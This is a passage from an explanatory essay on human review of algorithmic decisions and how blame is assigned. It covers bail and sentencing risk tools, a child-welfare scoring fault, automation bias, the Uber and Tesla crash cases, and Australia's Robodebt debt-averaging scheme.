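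At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain (its standard error is 14 points). The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. If they had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 percent. On those figures, jailing 17 of every 100 defendants prevented misconduct by one or two people.

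The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and responded to the recorded facts, such as age and previous arrests, in much the same way. They were also similar to their colleagues in political affiliation, sex, race and years of experience, but were less likely to be former police officers.

The difference lay in how judges used facts that the tool left out. Among the 28 who answered a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to race. Court records showed the weaker judges jailing people for having no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime,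 they cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

Part of the better judges' success may come from the release conditions they set rather than from prediction. They more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems, while the other judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, these judges improved outcomes as well as predicting them, which a tool that only recommends release or detention cannot do.

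The 90 percent figure describes one city and one tool. In the Dane County trial, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone did worse than the judge. When the judge could see the tool's recommendations, the judge disagreed with them in 25 percent of cases instead of 30, but made errors at the same rate. A court that automated bail because of Angelova and colleagues' results could make the mistakes found in Dane County. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crime, or looked separately at defendants of different races and ages, so a hidden preference for some other goal probably does not explain the judges' poor record.

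### Faulty scores in child welfare

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether experienced staff notice wrong outputs. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. For the highest scores, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that the tool had been misreading some records, often as zeros, and had displayed some wrong scores.

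De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When they investigated the underrated cases, the county offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15 percent for the others in that range, so the workers had evidently noticed real differences between the cases.

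The reviewers were less consistent at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of the calls whose displayed score meant that a supervisor had to approve closing them. When only the fault had triggered that requirement, they still investigated 57 percent. For a family, an investigation prompted by a mistaken score means an unnecessary visit from a social worker.

The workers did take the tool into account. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45 percent of calls, but they shifted towards higher-risk cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good overrides mainly to working conditions. The workers heard the call, could look up the original records that the tool had misread, and had learned the job before the tool existed. They also saw only a score. A neat summary of the faulty inputs might have exposed the error, or it might have led them not to check.

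This result is compatible with the one on bail because the hotline workers caught errors in the data by looking at correct data, whereas the judges were trying to improve on a tool whose data were mostly sound. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether the workers would have beaten a correctly working tool. Their evidence supports keeping someone who can notice a malfunction, which is a narrower job than second-guessing every forecast.

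### Overrides that serve another purpose

Calculations of the value of review assume that everyone agrees which answers are right, which was not the case in Virginia sentencing. In the early 2000s the state began scoring nonviolent offenders so that judges could keep low-risk ones out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to do so. The scores still had some influence, since offenders just below the cut-off for low risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it. But the total number locked up did not change, and there was no reliable evidence that reoffending fell.

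Many overrides involved young defendants. The tool gave them high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. Many of these overrides were errors if reoffending is the only measure, but they brought sentences closer to what the judges thought a young person deserved.

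In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that if judges had strictly followed the tool, there would have been less imprisonment overall but longer sentences for the young. A legislature could accept that trade-off or write leniency for the young into the recommendations. Letting each judge decide preserves mercy but makes it depend on who hears the case. Judges' discretion also limits what the software can achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from research on bail and sentencing that risk tools have so far had at most a modest effect on judges' decisions.

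### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or may act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated advice they would not have come up with themselves and cross-checked their instruments less. In a 2020 study, seeing a wrong answer from an AI made dermatologists less accurate.

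The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop trusting a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Automation bias lowers *c*, because the reviewer lets errors through, and aversion raises *f*. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the truth, and aversion in forecasting, where every method is sometimes wrong. A doctor checking a scan may therefore override the system too rarely, while a bail judge may override it too often, so telling all reviewers to be more sceptical would help the doctor but make the judge's decisions worse.

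The worst case is a reviewer who is more likely to override the system when it is right than when it is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. For such a reviewer, *c* is lower than *f*, and review adds errors unless the system is wrong more often than it is right.

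Working conditions affect how much a reviewer adds. Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on software more, according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. A reviewer who must clear 500 cases in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, which is too little time to read a medical file. The bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

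More time does little good if the reviewer has only the data the software used. The reviewer can then only weigh the same facts again, and Dawes's formulas beat experts at that task. The hotline workers were useful because they had the phone call and the original records. In Frances Walter's case, medical notes showed that she could not dress herself, but the reviewer cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days.

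Many operators require reviewers to justify an override. People who expect to answer for their decisions show less automation bias. But if only overrides need a justification, agreeing takes less effort and may also protect the reviewer from blame. Suppose the requirement halves all overrides, so that the reviewer from the first example corrects 20 percent of errors and spoils 2.5 percent of right answers. At a 10 percent error rate, the reviewer now fixes 2 cases per hundred and spoils 2.25, which is still a net loss. If the requirement instead cuts spoiling to 1 percent, the reviewer fixes 2 and spoils 0.9. For this reviewer to produce a net gain, the requirement has to deter bad overrides more than good ones, and an operator can find out whether it does only by tracking both. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including agreements, would avoid favouring either answer.

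### When review is worth keeping

Counting errors is too crude when some do far more harm than others, and reviewers cost money. A fuller test includes both.

e × c × B > (1 − e) × f × S + R

*B* is the harm avoided by correcting an error, *S* is the harm done by spoiling a right answer, and *R* is the cost of reviewing one case. Suppose 5 percent of an insurer's automated refusals to pay for another week of nursing-home care are wrong, and the reviewer again corrects 40 percent of the wrong decisions (*c*) and overturns 5 percent of the right ones (*f*). For every 100 refusals, the reviewer restores care to 2 patients who need it and grants 4.75 weeks that patients don't need. If a wrongful refusal does $20,000 of harm, an unneeded week costs $2,000 and each review costs $50, then review prevents $40,000 of harm at a cost of $14,500, so it is worth keeping even though it increases the number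 of errors.

That is a good argument for reviewing refusals and letting approvals through without review, as Medicare's WISeR programme does. But an operator might neglect this review because, in the example, the insurer pays the $14,500 and patients receive the $40,000.

An operator can also choose which cases to review. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose two cut-offs for the software's confidence score. Software decides the cases with very high or very low scores, and people decide those in between. If a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of those errors fall among 200 cases it marks as uncertain, people reviewing only those 200 cases would see 60 of the 100 errors.

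| Cases reviewed | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 45 | 5 more |
| The 200 uncertain ones | 24 | 7 | 17 fewer |
| The 800 confident ones | 16 | 38 | 22 more |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all cases, with *c* at 40 percent and *f* at 5 percent, but errors are much more common in the uncertain ones. Muric and Minton find in simulations that widening the middle band eventually brings very little benefit. The method also misses errors that the system makes with high confidence. A hospital model that rated asthmatics with pneumonia as low-risk with high confidence would never have sent them to a doctor for review. The operator might find such errors by checking a small random sample of high-confidence cases.

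Designers can also have software give advice only where it is likely to help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 papers in which people helped by an algorithm did better than both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16. In their own online experiment, people each made 25 hiring decisions with help from different versions of an algorithm. The best version was designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure. People using it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone. The applicants were hypothetical, but the experiment shows that people using software do poorly on average partly because of how designers divide the work.

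Reviewers are most useful when they have relevant information that the software lacks and when a court or agency can check whether they use it well. Angelova and colleagues found that judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the skill is at least partly stable. But their estimates were too imprecise to identify good individual judges reliably, and many reviewers handle too few cases with known outcomes to be assessed this way. Operators could also give the software the facts that good judges use, such as a defendant's finances, which might improve its recommendations and would leave the judges with less to add.

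Appeals are another way to select cases for review. Someone who contests a decision thinks it is wrong and may supply facts the software didn't have, so both *e* and *c* should be higher than in routine checks. An appeal also gives that person a chance to be heard, which the formula leaves out. But appeals help only people who know a decision went against them and are well enough to contest it.

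## How blame moves when a machine takes part in a decision

A patient can win an appeal without ever learning who was at fault. When Frances Walter lost her nursing-home cover, a medical director cited the software's estimate, while the company that made the software called it only a guide. People may blame such a decision on "the computer", on the worker closest to the harm, or on nobody.

### Blaming the computer

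The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how people use computers as scapegoats in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The excuse sounds plausible, she argued, because computers now do work that people used to do and answer for. She listed three other obstacles to holding anyone accountable. So many people contribute to a system that none of them seems to have caused the harm. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, which makes each one look like bad luck. Makers claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability for what it does. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The software was faulty, but the maker had also removed the physical safety locks that protected patients on earlier models.

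Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call a related practice *agency laundering* in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Someone launders their agency by handing a task to a technology and then letting the technology prevent others from getting an explanation they demand. Houston's school district, for example, used a company's scores to evaluate teachers. The company kept its method secret, so teachers who disputed their scores could not find out how the company had calculated them. But the district had chosen to rely on a method it could not explain. A district that used the same scores but explained and corrected them would still be answering for its decisions, so delegating a task is not laundering in itself.

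An organisation can get the same result without meaning to. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term *accountability sink* for an arrangement that separates a decision from anyone who could change it. An airline passenger who loses a seat can complain only to the gate staff, who cannot change the policy, and never meets the managers who wrote it. A rulebook can have this effect as well as software can. An organisation that blocks complaints also loses the information in them, so it may go on making the same mistake.

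### Blaming the nearest worker

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human version protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the worker operating it.

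One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, and the staff assumed the valve had closed. But it was stuck open, and the reactor was losing coolant. Early accounts stressed the staff's errors, but designers had given them a light that showed the command and not the valve's position.

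Makers of decision software can shift responsibility to its users in the same way, by stressing that a person has the final say. After Obermeyer's team found racial bias in software that selects patients for extra care, its maker replied that the software's recommendation was "just one of many data elements" doctors might use. Albright, who quotes this reply, doubts that it excuses much, because recommendations can strongly influence even people who have plenty of other information.

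### Blaming nobody

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for harm a machine causes. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways its maker could not have predicted and its user cannot prevent. If it then does harm, neither of them meets these conditions, and the machine itself cannot deserve blame.

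A common reply is that somebody always chose to use the machine. An insurer can foresee that its software will misjudge some patients, even if it cannot foresee which ones. It can then decide whether to test the software, how to handle complaints and whether to use the software at all. Daniel Tigard takes the reply further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility is a flexible practice with several parts, and that blaming someone for a bad choice is only one of them. People can also demand reasons from whoever can give them, and require someone to put things right. An insurer's managers can explain a decision and correct it even if none of them was careless.

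This reply refutes the claim that nobody *can* be responsible, but it does less for an affected person who cannot find the managers or make them answer. There may also be too many candidates for blame rather than too few, which the philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls "responsibility abundance". *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) discusses this term alongside Matthias's gap. When a loan officer, a software company and a compliance department all contributed to an unfair refusal, each can blame the other two.

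In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) worry that people who consult a chatbot instead of a lawyer or doctor give up professional responsibility, liability and recourse. They offer no data on how often this happens. A client whose lawyer uses a chatbot is in a better position, because courts have held such lawyers to account. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) describe fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for lawyers who relied on AI-generated material. There is little doubt about who is responsible in these cases, since a licensed lawyer who signs a document has agreed in advance to answer for it.

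### What Kentucky's judges did with a recommendation

People may decide differently when they expect to share the blame. Following a machine's recommendation gives them a *liability shield*, because they can blame whoever set the recommendation if the decision turns out badly. This effect is hard to measure because recommendations usually arrive with new predictions, so a judge may decide differently because of new information about the defendant rather than the shield.

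Kentucky introduced risk levels and bail recommendations separately. Court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 with a checklist, mostly about criminal history, then telephoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. Staff could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above), but not the score itself. In June 2011 a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money for release if a defendant's risk was low or moderate. Albright calls this lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and staff calculated risk the same way as before. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

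Albright sets out what a shield would do in a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant misses court or is rearrested after lenient bail, *B* the blame the judge would then face, and *J* the cost the judge attaches to the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail. The judge requires money when

p × B > J

Suppose *J* is 1 and *B* is 10, so the judge requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. If a recommendation of leniency halves the blame to 5, the cut-off rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk now gets lenient bail, although the judge knows nothing new about him. If recommendations only supplied information, judges who already knew the risk levels would have had no reason to change their decisions.

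Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from its previous rate of 31 percent, an increase of about half.

Some of this increase could still have come from information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To separate this effect from that of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just above and below the cutoffs between risk levels. Defendants who scored 13 and 14 were almost equally risky, but after June 2011 only those who scored 13 had both a milder label and a recommendation of leniency. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the label changed but the recommendation did not.

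| Line between risk levels | What changes at the line after June 2011 | Extra lenient bail just below the line, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high | Label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low and moderate | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the line between moderate and high risk, the gap grew by 6.2 points. Some of that growth could be due to judges hearing the label in cases where they hadn't before. At the other line, the label's effect before the law was 80 percent of its effect afterwards (7.9 divided by 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about four out of five cases. Allowing for the remaining fifth removes at most 1.6 points, so the recommendation itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of defendants just above the line between moderate and high risk got lenient bail, so the recommendation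 increased the rate of lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent.

A second check covered people accused of minor offences who scored 0 and had no record of missed court dates or convictions. A judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low-risk, yet the share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

The design rules out new information about risk as the main cause, but it does not measure blame. A liability shield fits the Kentucky results well, but judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing saved them from having to give a reason. Albright's evidence for the shield itself is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

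### When a shield improves decisions

Judges have a reason to be too harsh, because only mistaken releases come to light. A judge who wants to avoid blame will therefore jail some people it would have been better to release.

A shield can correct this. In the example above, suppose that the harm done by misconduct is 5 on the judge's scale, but the judge fears blame of 10. The recommendation that halves the blame then brings the judge's cut-off to the correct 20 percent. A shield that reduced the blame to 2 would raise the cut-off to 50 percent, and the judge would release people who ought to stay in jail. The best amount of protection depends on how far the blame the judge feared without a shield exceeded the harm.

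Kentucky's legislature evidently thought that its judges were too strict. Before the law, about 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but only 32 percent of all defendants got lenient bail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that jailing defendants in another city prevented little misconduct, which also suggests that many judges are too strict. But Albright measured the bail that judges set, not what defendants did afterwards, so the study cannot show that the new decisions were better.

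The protection also covers only people who follow the recommendation. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation is more exposed to blame than if there had been none. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. In a nursing-home case, a recommendation to stop paying would protect a reviewer who follows it and expose one who keeps paying. This would encourage wrongful refusals, which are the more damaging mistake because the patient bears most of the harm.

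### Experiments on blame

People cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, about 75 percent were honest if they had to write explicit rules for it, but only 12 to 16 percent were if they set a dial between accuracy and profit. Leib, Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity. Someone who chooses "profit" never has to tell the machine to lie, which makes the lie easier to excuse.

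The excuse may work better on the person who makes it than on anyone else. Leib and colleagues used real money to test how other people respond. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice for one choice or the other, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing the decision-maker, who lost three points for every one spent.

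| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment, human adviser | Points spent on punishment, AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

People who had acted selfishly without any advice drew 5.41 points of punishment. Those who had done so after selfish advice were punished about a fifth less, whether the advice came from a person or a machine. The judges held people slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a person, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, but they did not pay to punish them more. The judges could not punish the adviser, which may have led them to think less about where the advice came from.

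Nyilasy and colleagues found a much larger shift of responsibility towards people. In four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake with loans, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100, and the versions of the story differed only in whether the other member was a person or an AI. Ratings were 7 to 14 points higher when it was an AI, which is a small to fairly large difference (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations).

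The effect held when participants imagined being the team member. In one experiment they rated their own responsibility at 56 with an AI partner and 45 with a human one, while outside observers gave 64 and 55. Participants rated themselves less responsible than observers did, but having an AI partner raised both ratings by about the same amount. Participants seem to have reasoned that the AI was bound by its instructions, while a person was free to object. The scenarios were imaginary, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, so there is reason for some caution about the exact size of the effects.

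Freedom to object also mattered in an experiment on supervising a delivery drone. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch ten flights that ran into trouble and choose how to respond. The screen always showed six actions, but for some people a support system limited the choice to four, two or one of them. Everyone could also reject all the options, though people did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The last flight crashed whatever they chose.

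People with a single option felt much less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, who felt about equally responsible. The number of options accounted for about a third of the variation in their ranked answers. The single option also gave the best results on the earlier flights. People with only one option did not hold the system's developer any more responsible, so some of the responsibility they gave up did not go to anyone they were asked about.

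These experiments conflict less than they seem to. Köbis studied what people allow themselves to do before anyone judges them, while Nyilasy studied judgements after the harm. In the drone experiment, people lost their choice and felt less responsible, whereas in the bank scenarios the human was the only team member who seemed to have a choice. It is harder to reconcile the findings on whether using an AI makes blame worse than relying on a person does. Nyilasy found a clear difference in stated responsibility, while Leib found a slight one that disappeared when punishment cost money. People may therefore express more blame than they would act on.

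None of this suggests that a machine protects people from blame especially well. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. The Kentucky study seems to conflict with that finding, but the recommendation there came from the state legislature, which had chosen the threshold and written it into law, so a judge could point to elected officials as well as to a checklist. Software that an operator bought on its own authority may give its staff much less protection.

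### Two crashes with a person at the wheel

Fatal car crashes show where blame goes when a court has to decide. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

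The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded its record of her movement each time. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one.

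In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault between the company and its employee. Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked and watching the road was her job. But Uber had asked one person to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened, which people do badly, and had removed a system that might have helped when she failed.

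A jury divided the fault for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a system that steers and keeps a distance from other cars but requires the driver to supervise. He dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Fast Company, McGee later said, "I trusted the technology too much."

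In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set the compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Refusing would have saved Tesla money if it had owed only its share of the compensation.

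The victims' side argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed by business groups, replies that these safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief also warns that if adding one safety feature makes a manufacturer liable for leaving out others, manufacturers will add fewer.

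That warning is somewhat persuasive if Autopilot only made an ordinary car safer. It is less persuasive if Autopilot also made drivers less attentive, because the maker then helped create the danger that the missing safeguards would have reduced. McGee said he had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. The jury could accept that and still think, as it evidently did, that most of the fault was his.

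The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated July 9. That day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

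The two outcomes are hard to compare because Vasquez was an employee facing criminal charges, which require stronger proof, while McGee was a customer whose crash led to a civil suit against the maker. But the Florida jury saw evidence about Tesla's conduct that a settlement would have kept out of court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' side did not exist. A driver's mistake is easy to see and often easy to admit, but proof of the system's part may be stored on the maker's computers. A driverless taxi such as Waymo's has no driver to blame, and California's freeway ban applied to the company.

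## Automated benefit cuts and false debts

Unlike the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo, which were obvious failures at once, a fault in a benefits system can harm people for years before anyone in charge accepts that it is a fault. In the best-documented case, known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded that current and former welfare recipients repay benefits. The programme ran from 2015 to 2019, and many of the debts did not exist.

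### A year's wages divided by 26

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings, and the department compared the reports with tax records, which usually gave only a total for the year. Robodebt divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported, the software calculated a debt.

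In a simplified example, a woman earns $1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no other income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. Her wages for the year total $15,600, an average of $600 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $1,200 | $0 |
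| What averaging assumes she earned | $600 | $600 |
| Correct cut to her benefit | Not on benefit | $0 |
| Cut after averaging | Not on benefit | ($600 − $150) × 0.5 = $225 |

Averaging therefore produces a debt of 13 × $225, or $2,925, for a woman who owes nothing. If she had no reasonable excuse for failing to supply information, the department could add a 10 percent fee, bringing the total to $3,217.50.

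Her total for the year is correct, so the debt looks well founded. Averaging is harmless for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but for others it can count wages from months in work as income in months on benefit. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The department had a warning before the scheme began. In November 2014 a project officer tested the method on old records, and it produced a debt in 94 percent of cases. Nearly everyone may have under-reported their income, or the method may have found debts whether or not they existed. Only a comparison with payslips could have shown which explanation was right.

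### Removing the officer who asked for payslips

Averaging was more than 30 years old. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who found a mismatch asked the recipient for payslips and then, if necessary, wrote to the employer. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every other way of finding the real figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which examined the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, found that this older practice had apparently produced few overestimates or complaints.

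It was also slow. Officers could investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year, according to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper from the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government. At that rate, the department would have needed 43 years to investigate the 866,857 unexamined mismatches it had from three tax years. The most automated version of Robodebt, launched in July 2016, sent about 20,000 letters a week and could have got through them in 43 weeks.

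It reached that speed by dropping the officer's search. If a recipient didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software used the average. Officials expected savings of about $1 billion, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that only automatic averaging could have delivered them. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, which found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying these debts. The officers, like the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, had been useful because they could obtain facts that the software didn't have.

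### The letter and the burden of proof

In its letters, the department asked people about earnings from up to six years earlier, although its website had advised them to keep their income records for six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help. Many people had since stopped receiving benefits and moved house, so they never got the letter. The software treated their silence as a failure to disprove the debt.

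People who did get the letter often couldn't tell what to do with it. The department at first left its specialist helpline number off the letters, and neither the letters nor the website clearly explained that the department would average any income people did not enter. A witness told an Australian Senate inquiry that people guessed the answers to questions they did not understand because the online form would not let them continue otherwise.

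Shifting the burden of proof did as much damage as the arithmetic. Previously, an officer had to look for evidence of a debt, but now the recipient had to find evidence against one. The woman in the example could clear herself with records showing no wages for 13 fortnights, but she would have no payslips for the time she wasn't working, so she would need her old employer to confirm when she left.

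In 2014, a departmental lawyer suggested that letters mention a possible debt without stating an amount. The director developing the scheme wrote to colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

### Appeals that corrected one debt at a time

Officials knew that some debts would be wrong. According to evidence to the royal commission, staff and the department's lawyers agreed that internal reviews and appeals would deal with this risk. But if only one person in 20 successfully contests a false debt, the other 19 still pay money they don't owe.

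Successful appeals didn't change the rule either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, and the department didn't appeal them to the next level, where a ruling would have been public. The department adjusted the debt in question and kept averaging everyone else's income. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against Robodebt five times and testified that he then lost his post, according to The New Daily (2024).

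The ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and criticised the letters and the website, but not the averaging. Meers and colleagues, who worked on that investigation, called the debts "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available" to the department. By that standard, the $2,925 debt would also count as accurate, because the department had the woman's yearly total and had not asked her employer for anything else.

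Court cases ended the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with no debt to rule on. Deanna Amato sued next. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded Amato's case that November and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

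### Who knew, and what happened to them

Some officials had known about the legal problem from the start. The royal commission found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. The royal commission also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had been warned that the plan required new legislation but did nothing to make sure the departments prepared it.

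The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and the head of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had not acted corruptly. It reasoned that Morrison had put forward 51 budget proposals at once and was entitled to rely on his departments' assurance that this one needed no new law.

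Nobody faces prosecution as a result, because the key admissions by Withnell and Wilson are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the commission thought the remaining evidence too weak. Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission reported in 2024 that 12 officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It could penalise only those still in the service.

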